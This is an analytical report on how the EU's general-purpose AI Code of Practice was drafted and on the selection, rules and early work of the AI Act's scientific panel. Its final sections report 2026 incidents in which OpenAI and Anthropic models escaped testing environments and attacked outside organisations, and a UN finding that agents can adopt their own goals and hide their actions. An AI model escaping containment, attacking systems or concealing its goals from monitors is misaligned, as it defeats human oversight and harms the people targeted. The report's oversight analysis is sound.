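Some of the loss of transparency had begun earlier. In the first draft, the chairs wanted companies to publish both their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with sensitive details removed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, complained in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that the general transparency commitments had been severely diminished. It also objected that the chairs now discouraged companies from sharing evaluations, after encouraging larger companies to do so in the previous draft.

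It is hard to say who was responsible for the final changes. The chairs were the named authors, but the AI Office gave them legal advice and did not always like what they wrote. Companies and governments lobbied both. The final round settled the remaining disputes but is the least documented, because the final safety chapter, unlike the second draft, does not explain its changes, and the chairs' confidentiality declarations last until 2030.

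Within about three weeks of the code's publication, major companies had agreed to sign it and the AI Office and the AI Board had approved it. They would probably not have moved so quickly if any of them had still had serious objections. The chairs therefore probably knew by July what each party would refuse to accept, and had written the final text accordingly.

### What was outside the chairs' control

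The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a joint statement that the safety chapter's drafters issued with the final text. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world but said it had required difficult trade-offs and faced challenging legal constraints. Most of the statement was about what the Commission should do next.

Their main concern was how many companies the rules would cover. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the duties on systemic risk, and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They could not change the threshold, so they asked the Commission to raise it or to give companies a quick way to show that a model was not among the most advanced.

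The law also limited what the chairs could do for whistleblowers. Their first two drafts included a separate commitment on the subject, but the protections in existing EU law had gaps that a voluntary code could not close. In their statement, they recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for anonymous reports.

The Commission also decided staffing, which was well outside the chairs' drafting role, so the chairs could only make recommendations. They supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also asked for a unit to follow developments in advanced AI, because the existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines.

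Article 56 lists the summary of training data, a subject that mattered greatly to rightsholders, as a topic for a code, but the AI Office wrote the template for it. All providers of general-purpose models must use the template, even if they do not sign the voluntary code that the chairs wrote.

### Legal effect and signatories

The AI Office and the AI Board published their assessments of the code on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties on general-purpose models took effect. They found the code adequate, which gave it legal effect. However, Samwald and colleagues wrote in their chapter of the code that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

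A formal European standard would have had a stronger effect than the code, because companies that follow one are legally presumed to comply. Under the Act, the code is meant to fill the gap until such a standard exists. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU through a further legal act, but the Act is unclear about what that would change for companies that have not signed.

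The chairs had some leverage over companies because the European Commission could have imposed common rules if the drafting had failed. For companies that sign, the Commission said it would focus enforcement on whether they keep to the code, which would make enforcement more predictable and reduce their paperwork. The Commission can also take their commitments into account when setting fines. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means and may receive more requests for information.

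The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the US, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. An earlier count was 26, and the Commission does not explain the difference. Meta is the most prominent Western developer not on the list, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing.

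Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The Act expressly allows partial signing only when a provider whose models pose no systemic risk leaves out the safety rules. By accepting xAI's choice, the Commission in effect turned the three chapters into separate codes. This suited companies, but it let a developer accept the safety experts' work and reject the copyright lawyers' work.

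### Enforcement and the Signatory Taskforce

Just before enforcement began in August 2026, OpenAI described how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026). The AI Office now uses the chairs' text as its main standard for monitoring companies that signed the code.

The chairs no longer interpret the code. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, officials explained how companies could study the use of a released model as part of their monitoring duties. They also discussed what companies must publish about their web crawlers, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

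The same meeting also discussed the code's "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to consider releasing a less safe model if its competitors have already done so. The AI Office said that companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedural safeguards. How strictly it applies those conditions could matter as much to safety as many of the disputes over wording. But the AI Office is working out what the code means with the companies the code is supposed to restrain, in a body set up by the signatories. The independent experts and civil society groups that took part in the drafting have no equivalent place in that body.

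The AI Office is expected to review the code at least every two years, so a first review is due by mid-2027. The chairs wanted independent experts and other stakeholders to contribute to regular reviews, and wanted a way to make emergency updates in rare cases. None of this gives the original 13 a continuing role.

### The code on AI-generated content

The AI Office recruited the drafters of the second code, which covers marking and labelling AI-generated content, on nearly the same terms as the chairs of the first code. The second code's co-chairs included Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, and Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa.

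The experts had far fewer participants than the first chairs and held three rounds of consultation, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) noted that they published two drafts before the final version, whereas the first code had gone through three drafts.

The new code has one section for providers of generative AI systems and one for deployers, the organisations that use such systems. Providers must mark audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that AI made or altered them. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The experts also included an optional EU icon for the labels.

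Two differences address problems that arose with the first code. The experts clearly separated measures that the AI Act requires from voluntary ones, which makes it harder to accuse them of adding duties to the law. While they worked, the Commission also prepared guidelines on the legal meaning of the labelling rules. With the first code, the AI Office did not raise the question of which matters belonged in guidelines until the chairs had published a draft. The new arrangement gives the experts a clearer task but leaves more of the legal interpretation to officials.

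This time the code was designed to let a company sign just the section that applies to it. Firms that make tools for marking or detecting AI content can join too. To appear on the initial list of signatories, companies had to apply by 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission. The legal duties took effect on 2 August, as Constantin reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rules.

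Known signatories include Anthropic and the advertising group Dentsu, which announced in August that it was the first global company of its kind to sign. Anthropic said its future Claude models would produce watermarked text. Such a watermark slightly changes the model's word choices in a pattern that software can detect but readers cannot.

Critics argued that this must make the writing worse. Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the experts had discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, as Uuk reports. Pedreschi agreed. The threshold is a small example of how these codes are made. Companies advised on what was technically feasible, part-time experts chose a number, and that number now affects text that AI models produce for the public.

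## How the 60 members of the EU scientific panel were chosen

The rules for choosing the scientific panel are much more detailed than those for choosing the chairs of the general-purpose AI code. The AI Act requires members to have scientific or technical expertise in AI and to be independent of AI companies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* adds national quotas, a rule on gender balance and a ban on certain ties to industry. The European Commission set out the remaining criteria in a public call.

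### From the call to the appointments

The Commission opened the call on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and closed it on 14 September. Applicants had 90 days, compared with 26 for people applying to be chairs of the code.

By then the Commission was already behind schedule. The AI Act's advisory bodies were supposed to be in place by 2 August 2025. In *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025), published the day before, the Commission reported only that it had adopted the panel's rules and that the call was open. It announced that it had appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The delay did less harm than it might have because the AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, but the new members had only two months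 to prepare.

The Commission did not say in its announcement how many people had applied. The University of Hamburg (2026) put the number at more than 1,000 when it reported the appointment of Judith Simon, one of its professors. If that is right, fewer than 6% of applicants got a seat. Kai Zenner, who works for the MEP Axel Voss and took part in the negotiations on the AI Act, had earlier written of "hundreds of applicants" in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025).

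The Commission chose 60 members, the most the regulation allows, after consulting the AI Board. Members serve for two years, and the Commission can reappoint them any number of times. It can dismiss those who stop meeting the rules on independence or confidentiality. Applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat went on a reserve list, which lasts as long as the panel's term. If the Commission dismisses a member, it looks for a replacement on that list first.

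The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair from among its members by simple majority, and the European Commission appoints them. According to the Commission, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

### Expertise and application papers

Applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields. The table summarises the fields listed in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025).

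| Field | Examples |
|---|---|
| Evaluating models | Benchmarks, adversarial testing, forecasts of what AI will be able to do |
| Assessing risk | Risk modelling, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) |
| Reducing risk by technical means | Safety training, filters, watermarks, incident response |
| Misuse and deployment | Chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, discrimination, harm to fundamental rights |
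| Cyber offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws, autonomous attacks |
| Developers' own security | Theft or leaks of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Emergent risks | Deceptive behaviour, loss of control, self-replication, AI that improves itself |
| Measuring computing power | Checking how much computation a company used to train a model |

The list is narrower than the panel's legal remit. National authorities can ask the panel for help with other kinds of AI system, but the Commission limited this first call to general-purpose models because the rules for those models were about to take effect. The regulation also mentions expertise in fundamental rights, equality and particular sectors of the economy, "as appropriate". The call grouped rights and discrimination in one field with weapons and manipulation.

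Applicants needed a PhD in a relevant subject or equivalent experience. They also needed professional experience and a proven scientific impact on AI research or on the study of AI's effects. Accepting equivalent experience matters because some people who test advanced models have never had an academic career. The two PhD candidates among the code's vice-chairs would also have needed equivalent experience to qualify.

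Applicants submitted a letter of up to two pages, a CV of preferably no more than four pages, and a declaration of interests. They could write in any official EU language, although the Commission encouraged English. They could also add a statement vouching for their expertise from a public authority in an EU country or in one of three associated countries. The call did not provide for interviews, but AI Office staff checked applications against public information such as publications, mainly to look for conflicts of interest.

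National governments could use the optional statement to support their preferred candidates. Zenner urged the Commission to look for the best people itself rather than trust such recommendations blindly.

### The nationality rule

At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of the 30 EEA countries should have between one and three members. The Commission can depart from this if a country has no qualified applicant or if the panel would otherwise lack expertise it needs.

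On a panel of 60, this means at least 48 EEA nationals and at most 12 nationals of other countries. Giving every EEA country one seat takes up 30 seats and leaves the Commission 30 to fill more freely. The table shows the result, counted from the European Commission's list of members.

| Members per country | Countries | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
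| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| One | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 16 |
| None | Liechtenstein | 0 |
| Outside the EEA | Canada, UK and US (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

The panel therefore has 49 EEA nationals, one more than the minimum. Under the regulation, the other 11 include the Swiss member, Vincent Lenders, because Switzerland is not in the EEA. It does belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), as the three associated countries do, and the Commission loosely described the quota as covering "EU or EFTA Member States" when it announced the call. Zenner also counted Switzerland towards the quota.

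The quota is based on members' nationality, regardless of where they work. Veselka Boeva, the Bulgarian member, works at a Swedish university, where the research group HINTS announced the appointment. Three members who work at a research centre in Cambridge, UK, count towards the EEA quota because they are Irish, Italian and Spanish nationals. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who count as non-EEA members because they are nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China. The quota ensures that nearly every EEA country has a national on the panel, but it does little to ensure that members work in the EEA.

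According to Zenner, the member states insisted on the quota so that each would get a seat. They could do so because the Commission needed their approval to adopt the regulation. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready to deal with the most advanced AI, and wanted the Commission to make full use of the exceptions. The Commission hardly used them. All 27 EU countries have a member, and the only country covered by the quota without one is Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 inhabitants.

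It is hard to tell whether this lowered the standard, because the Commission has not published a ranking of the applicants. The limits do seem to have affected the outcome, since the EU's five most populous countries all have the maximum of three members and the Commission filled 11 of the 12 seats open to the rest of the world. Without the quota, it would quite possibly have chosen more Germans, French people, Britons or Americans. But the panel also supports national authorities, which may find its help easier to use if a member knows their country, and the member states might not have approved the regulation without the quota.

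The rule on gender is much weaker. The Commission must aim for balance as far as possible, and when two candidates are equally qualified it must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

### The declaration of interests

Every applicant had to complete a declaration with eight questions, and the European Commission rejects incomplete forms. The Commission asks about ties to companies, public bodies and non-profits with an interest in the panel's work. Applicants therefore had to declare a grant from a foundation that campaigns on AI risk, just as they would a grant from Google.

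Applicants first list their jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and legal work for such organisations over the past five years. They then state whether, in the same period, they took part in an organisation's internal decisions or had a vote on its scientific advisory body.

The third question is about research funding, again over five years. It covers grants, sponsorship, fellowships and help in kind received by either the applicant or the applicant's "research entity". If "research entity" means a whole university, most professors at large universities would probably have to answer yes.

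The question on investments, by contrast, covers only current holdings. Applicants must declare shares or other stock worth more than €10,000 in any one company, or a stake that carries at least 5% of the votes. The €10,000 threshold applies to each company separately, so someone with €9,000 in each of ten AI companies would not have to declare any of it here. A conscientious applicant would mention these holdings under the final question, which asks for anything else that could appear to undermine their independence.

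Applicants must also declare patents, copyrights and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect. They must also say whether, in the past five years, they gave expert opinions or testimony on an organisation's behalf in legislative, regulatory or court proceedings, or held any post in which they represented interests or defended an opinion on AI. Many people from campaign groups would have to answer yes.

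The question about relatives covers spouses, registered partners, parents and children, including a spouse's children. It leaves out siblings and unregistered partners. Applicants need to report only what they know, but there is no minimum value for reporting.

Answering yes does not disqualify an applicant. Commission officials assess the answers as they do for ordinary expert groups, and can appoint the applicant, appoint them with restrictions or reject them. Unlike ordinary groups, the panel has no seats for representatives of a common interest, so anyone too close to industry would have to seek a place on the advisory forum instead.

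Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change. The panel's secretariat handles conflicts of interest that arise later. The AI Office provides the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, so the AI Office again helps to judge the independence of its own advisers.

Outsiders can check more about the panel members than they could about the chairs of the code, because the European Commission publishes the members' declarations with their biographies. However, neither the call nor the regulation expressly requires officials to publish their assessment of each declaration or any restrictions they imposed.

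### Two versions of the independence rule

The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission's regulation and the call both turn this into a ban on working for a provider or having a contract with one. The regulation adds the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity" after the ban, but the call omits them. The ban in the call also starts when a person applies, whereas the one in the regulation covers only the term of office.

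The call's wording excludes anyone with a contract of any kind. Taken literally, this would rule out everybody who pays for a chatbot subscription, which the Commission cannot have intended. The extra words in the regulation let officials ignore such trivial contracts, but might also let them accept a more serious one, such as a paid consultancy, if they thought it would not influence the adviser. Alternatively, the extra words may only explain the reason for the ban, in which case the two texts mean much the same.

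The regulation is binding, but it leaves the selection criteria to the call. The Commission could therefore be stricter when choosing members than when later deciding whether to dismiss one over a new contract.

Neither version covers everything people might consider a tie to industry. Former employees of AI companies can join, and so can shareholders, as long as they declare their interests. *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, a forum post that encouraged AI safety researchers to apply, summarised the rule too strictly as no employment, consulting or financial interest.

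The wording matters most for people who test AI models for a living. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies whether AI could cause catastrophic harm, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. A freelance tester with a contract from one of these companies would be ineligible under the call's wording but might be eligible under the regulation's. The difference matters less for a salaried researcher at an organisation like METR, because any contract is between the AI company and the researcher's employer. Read literally, neither version excludes that researcher, even if the employer depends heavily on work for AI companies.

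The Commission itself hires such organisations. The Irish Times reported that it has given contracts to METR, the testing company EquiStamp and the non-profit Epoch AI to support its work on loss of control. Neither version of the ban is aimed at contracts with the Commission, but a panel member whose employer has one could end up advising the AI Office on methods that the employer sells to it.

If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, the regulation requires it to consider whether this could bias the member's current work for the panel. If so, it gives that work to another member. In other situations, officials must consider possible conflicts each time they assign a task.

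For people from evaluation organisations, the declaration of interests is therefore a more important safeguard than the ban. They have to list their employer under the first question and any relevant research support it received under the third. Officials can then keep them off work on a particular company's model while still using what they know about testing.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wanted a stricter approach and wrote to the Commission in September 2024, nine months before the call opened. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), it argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. The ICCL said that the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest in these conditions and had to eliminate them.

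ICCL also warned that if the panel is not objectively impartial, an AI company could get a court to overturn a decision that relied on the panel's advice. It cited a pharmaceutical company's successful challenge in March 2024. A single adviser with a conflict of interest could therefore put such a decision at risk.

Zenner took nearly the opposite view. The best people in AI often have some connection with industry, whether through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models. Zenner saw no problem in this as long as enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group.

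The law falls between the two positions. It requires each member to be independent, so a balanced group is not enough. But Article 68, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts, which implies that some will remain.

ICCL expected the Commission to find excellent experts without conflicts easily, since the Commission and the member states fund so many of them. More than 1,000 people applied, which partly supports this view. But the Commission needed people in eight specialised fields and from up to 30 countries, and in some of those fields the most relevant experience comes from working with AI companies. A complete ban on experts with conflicts would probably have kept some of the best evaluators off the panel, although the Commission could have limited exceptions to the fields where it had no alternative.

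### Who was chosen

Most of the members work at universities, according to the European Commission. The others come from civil society, independent research or organisations linked to the public sector. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

The University of Cambridge reported that three members, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, are at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and that two more, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to be. The rules limit the number of members from each EEA country but not from each institution. Five is a lot for one centre on a panel of 60, especially as one of the five is the chair, though the subject is specialised and few places have studied it for long.

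AI safety organisations were also well represented. The forum post had welcomed the panel as something many in the field had been asking for, because it would bring technical expertise into regulation. One of those chosen was Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, which announced the appointment in *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Mazeika has one of Lithuania's two seats. The panel's two UK nationals are Adam Gleave and Jacob Hilton, and the two from the US are Miles Brundage and Michael Chen.

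This is fairly close to what Zenner had asked for before the selection. Zenner thought earlier European expert groups had too many generalists who knew public policy better than the technology. The new panel, in Zenner's view, needed independent evaluators, foreign experts and people in their 20s and 30s who would do the work. Zenner believed the vice-chairs of the code had shown the value of such people by bringing practical expertise and putting in many hours.

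Four of the code's 13 drafters are now on the panel: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. Samwald's university, MedUni Vienna, presented his appointment as continuing its role in shaping European AI regulation (*Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel*, 2026).

These four have regained some influence over how the AI Office applies the code. They know why the text says what it does, which should help the AI Office decide whether a company is following it. They may also be slower than others to see its faults, and the declaration of interests does little to address this. But they hold only four of the 60 seats, and the panel needs a majority of its members to issue a formal warning about a model.

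## What the scientific panel can do, and what it did in its first six months

The scientific panel can warn the AI Office, advise it and ask it to obtain information, but it cannot order a company to do anything. The European Commission's regulation on the panel sets a separate procedure for each power, and officials make the final decision in each. The table shows how many of the 60 members must support each step.

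| Procedure | Who starts it | Members needed | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Any members | 31 | AI Office acts or closes the alert within two weeks |
| Request for company information | The rapporteur for a task | 20 | AI Office agrees or refuses within two weeks |
| Hearing with outside parties | Members, through the chair | 3 | Secretariat organises the hearing if it agrees |
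| Help for a national authority | The authority | None | AI Office agrees or refuses within two weeks |

### Qualified alerts

A qualified alert is a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert must include the developer's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

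The systemic-risk ground lets the panel flag a capable model that is not covered by the stricter rules because its training used less computing power than the law's threshold. The Commission can then decide whether to classify it as a systemic-risk model.

Members can start preparing an alert at any time. Issuing it requires a simple majority of the whole panel, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure could change this in practice, because they must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Whether the panel could adopt an alert this way depends on how it words those rules.

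The AI Office has two weeks to respond to an alert once the alert is complete, and it can ask for more information before it treats the alert as complete. In response, it can seek information from the developer, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take particular measures, but it must inform the AI Board first. It can also close the alert without taking any of these steps.

The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for company information or for help to a national authority, but not when it closes an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but the regulation does not mention publishing alerts. Members also have a duty of confidentiality. The AI Office could therefore reject the panel's most serious kind of warning without the public learning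 of it.

### Requests for company information

Judging a model may require documents that only its developer has. The rapporteur, the panel member who leads a task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them if at least a third of the panel's members agree. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot go ahead without the information and that the request covers only what the task needs.

If the AI Office agrees, it prepares a request for the Commission to send to the company, which is legally required to reply. If the company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

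Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two other members, may see the documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first explain how they will keep the material confidential, and the AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder to vote on an alert. If the documents suggest that a model is dangerous, only three members will have read them, and at least 28 others must trust their judgement. As the regulation is worded, members who start an alert themselves would have to persuade the Commission to appoint a rapporteur before they could get any documents, because only a rapporteur can request information.

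### Classification, evaluations and national authorities

The panel also advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk class and helps to develop benchmarks, evaluation methods and templates. The regulation does not set a voting threshold for this work. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the panel's chair. It considers members' expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns, and must consult them before appointing them. With three people per task, the panel could carry out 20 tasks at once without assigning anyone to more than one.

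The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf. Such outside testing could fill a gap in enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

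National market surveillance authorities, which check that products follow the rules, can ask for the panel's help through the AI Office, but must explain why they need it. The AI Office then considers how much capacity the panel has and whether all member states have effective access to it, so in practice it rations the experts' time. The panel can also support investigations that involve several countries and help the AI Office when the EU reviews a national measure against an AI product.

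### A hypothetical alert

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model and states that it used too little computing power for the law to presume systemic risk. A panel member who studies cyberattacks then finds that the model can break into a common type of hospital software without human help.

The member tells four colleagues, and the five begin drafting an alert. They want to see the developer's test results, but officials have not appointed a rapporteur, so they repeat the experiment instead. They consider asking for a hearing with outside security researchers but decide against it because the secretariat would have to publish the conclusions, which might help attackers.

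The draft goes to all 60 members and needs 31 votes to pass. Thirty-three vote for it, six vote against and 21 do not vote. If four of the supporters had not voted, it would have failed, even with 29 votes for and six against.

The panel sends the alert through the AI Office's secure interface on 1 March. On 5 March, the AI Office asks for the full records of the experiments, which the panel supplies on 12 March. The alert is now complete, so the AI Office has until 26 March to decide.

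On 26 March, after informing the AI Board, the AI Office decides to seek the developer's test results and training records. It could instead have closed the alert, which would have ended the five members' work. The secretariat consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. Nearly four weeks after the panel sent the alert, officials have opened an inquiry, but the model is still on the market. Stricter steps could follow if the developer's answers confirm the danger.

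### Time and pay

In its call for applicants, the European Commission told members to attend meetings "systematically", prepare for them and comment on documents. They must also answer messages from the chair and the secretariat, and cannot send a substitute. Neither the call nor the regulation specifies how many hours this should take.

Ordinary members had at least three meetings of the whole panel in the first six months, two regular and one special. The chair and vice-chair had more to do. Uuk reported that they attended meetings of the advisory forum on 16 November and the AI Board on 18 November. The panel itself met on 23 November.

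The Commission pays members only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. It does not pay them for attending meetings or commenting on papers, and the regulation provides no fee for chairing the panel. If the budget allows, the Commission reimburses travel and, where the secretariat considers it appropriate, subsistence. The code's chairs, by comparison, could not earn any fee.

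The regulation provides for "adequate remuneration" but sets no daily rate. It refers to the Commission's existing rules, notably the article on outside experts in the EU's financial regulation. The €450 daily maximum for ordinary expert groups is a rough guide to what the Commission has considered reasonable, though it may not apply to a panel with its own legal basis.

As the regulation is worded, members are not paid for work they start themselves, including preparing an alert. If the AI Office acts on an alert, it may pay the three members appointed to advise on what to do next.

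Without this rule, members could earn fees by starting their own investigations. The Commission would lose control of the cost, and critics could say the experts had a financial motive to raise alarms. But independent experts are most useful to a regulator when they notice something it has missed. Under these terms, looking for such problems is easiest for members whose employers let them do it during paid hours, such as universities or non-profits already studying the same risks.

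Help for national authorities is harder to classify. The authority makes the request, but the AI Office approves it and the Commission appoints the rapporteur. The Commission could reasonably treat the help as work the AI Office has requested, although that isn't stated in the regulation.

### Meetings from June to November 2026

The panel held its first regular meeting remotely. The terms of its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, last as long as the panel's, and the Commission can renew them once.

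On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. According to the Commission's page on the panel, they discussed recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their developers' control, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI.

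The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November in Brussels, with some members joining online, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. AI Office staff described their first enforcement actions and the subjects they needed scientific advice on, and invited members to suggest more subjects. The panel then discussed the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

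Nearly six months after the appointments, the panel was still deciding what its first work in these areas should cover. Its sixty members had other jobs and needed time to organise themselves, but they had started late, and enforcement had begun in August.

The panel's public output was small. The Commission's page, last updated on 5 November, included no opinion, qualified alert or rules of procedure, and the Commission's account of the November meeting mentioned none. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the rules of procedure without undue delay, so either the panel had not adopted them or the secretariat was late in publishing them. Until they are public, outsiders cannot tell whether an alert could pass by silence procedure. The absence of a published alert is weaker evidence that the panel sent none, because it could have sent one in confidence.

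The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate expert body set up by the United Nations, responded publicly sooner than the EU panel. It has 40 members, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio also sits on the EU panel. On 21 September, the UN panel released a brief on one of the summer's incidents, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that the developer had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing.

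The UN panel writes assessments for governments in general, whereas the EU panel advises a regulator that may have to keep its inquiries confidential. The EU panel can still publish opinions, but by 5 November the Commission's page did not list one on an incident that many of the panel's members were well qualified to assess.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel's influence is clearest in the AI Office's inquiries into two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

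The European Commission said in November that, since the special meeting on 9 October, the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to the two companies. The AI Office had already started the inquiry, so the panel did not prompt it.

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in late August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. The Commission asked how they protected their models from theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored the use of released models. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

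On 9 October, the day of the special meeting, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had named the two companies in an interview and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which cites Euronews.

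In the panel's opening session that day, Virkkunen said the first requests had covered security, including whether models ran in environments they could not escape. In Dublin five days later, she listed security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use, the same subjects as in August. So the requests that made news in October were probably the August ones or a continuation of them.

According to Uuk's 24 November summary, the journalist Maximilian Henning reported that the Commission had then asked both companies for additional information. The questions closely match those the Commission described when it credited the panel.

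| | First requests | Additional questions |
|---|---|---|
| When | From late August | After 9 October and by 24 November |
| To whom | Developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic by 9 October | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Subjects | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring of use | All the incidents, any effects in the EU, changes to risk assessment and safety practices, reports that new models are harder to monitor |
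| Panel's known part | None | Contributed questions |

The AI Office most likely began the inquiry on its own, discussed the incidents with the panel, and then sent more specific questions that drew on the members' suggestions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the breaches to October. If those requests include the additional questions, the Office sent those questions within about three weeks of the special meeting.

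The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel. Any competent investigator would have asked how many incidents there were and whether they affected the EU. The question about monitoring is more likely to have come from the panel, which had discussed monitoring on 9 October. But this evidence is only circumstantial, and the Commission has an interest in presenting its new advisers as useful.

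The panel also seems to have contributed informally, since the Commission described the questions as additions to the AI Office's own requests and did not mention a rapporteur or the support of 20 members. The informal route is quicker and lets any member suggest a question, but it doesn't give the panel the access to companies' answers that a rapporteur can obtain through a formal request. The AI Office can therefore choose how much of the replies to share.

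The incidents also show why the panel might not have used its power to issue an alert. The companies had disclosed them, and the AI Office was already asking questions, so officials would have learned little from an alert. The power matters more when the AI Office has not noticed a risk or is reluctant to act on it.

### Whether the AI Act covers the incidents

The AI Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. According to Constantin, lawyers said the exemption put testing outside the Act's scope.

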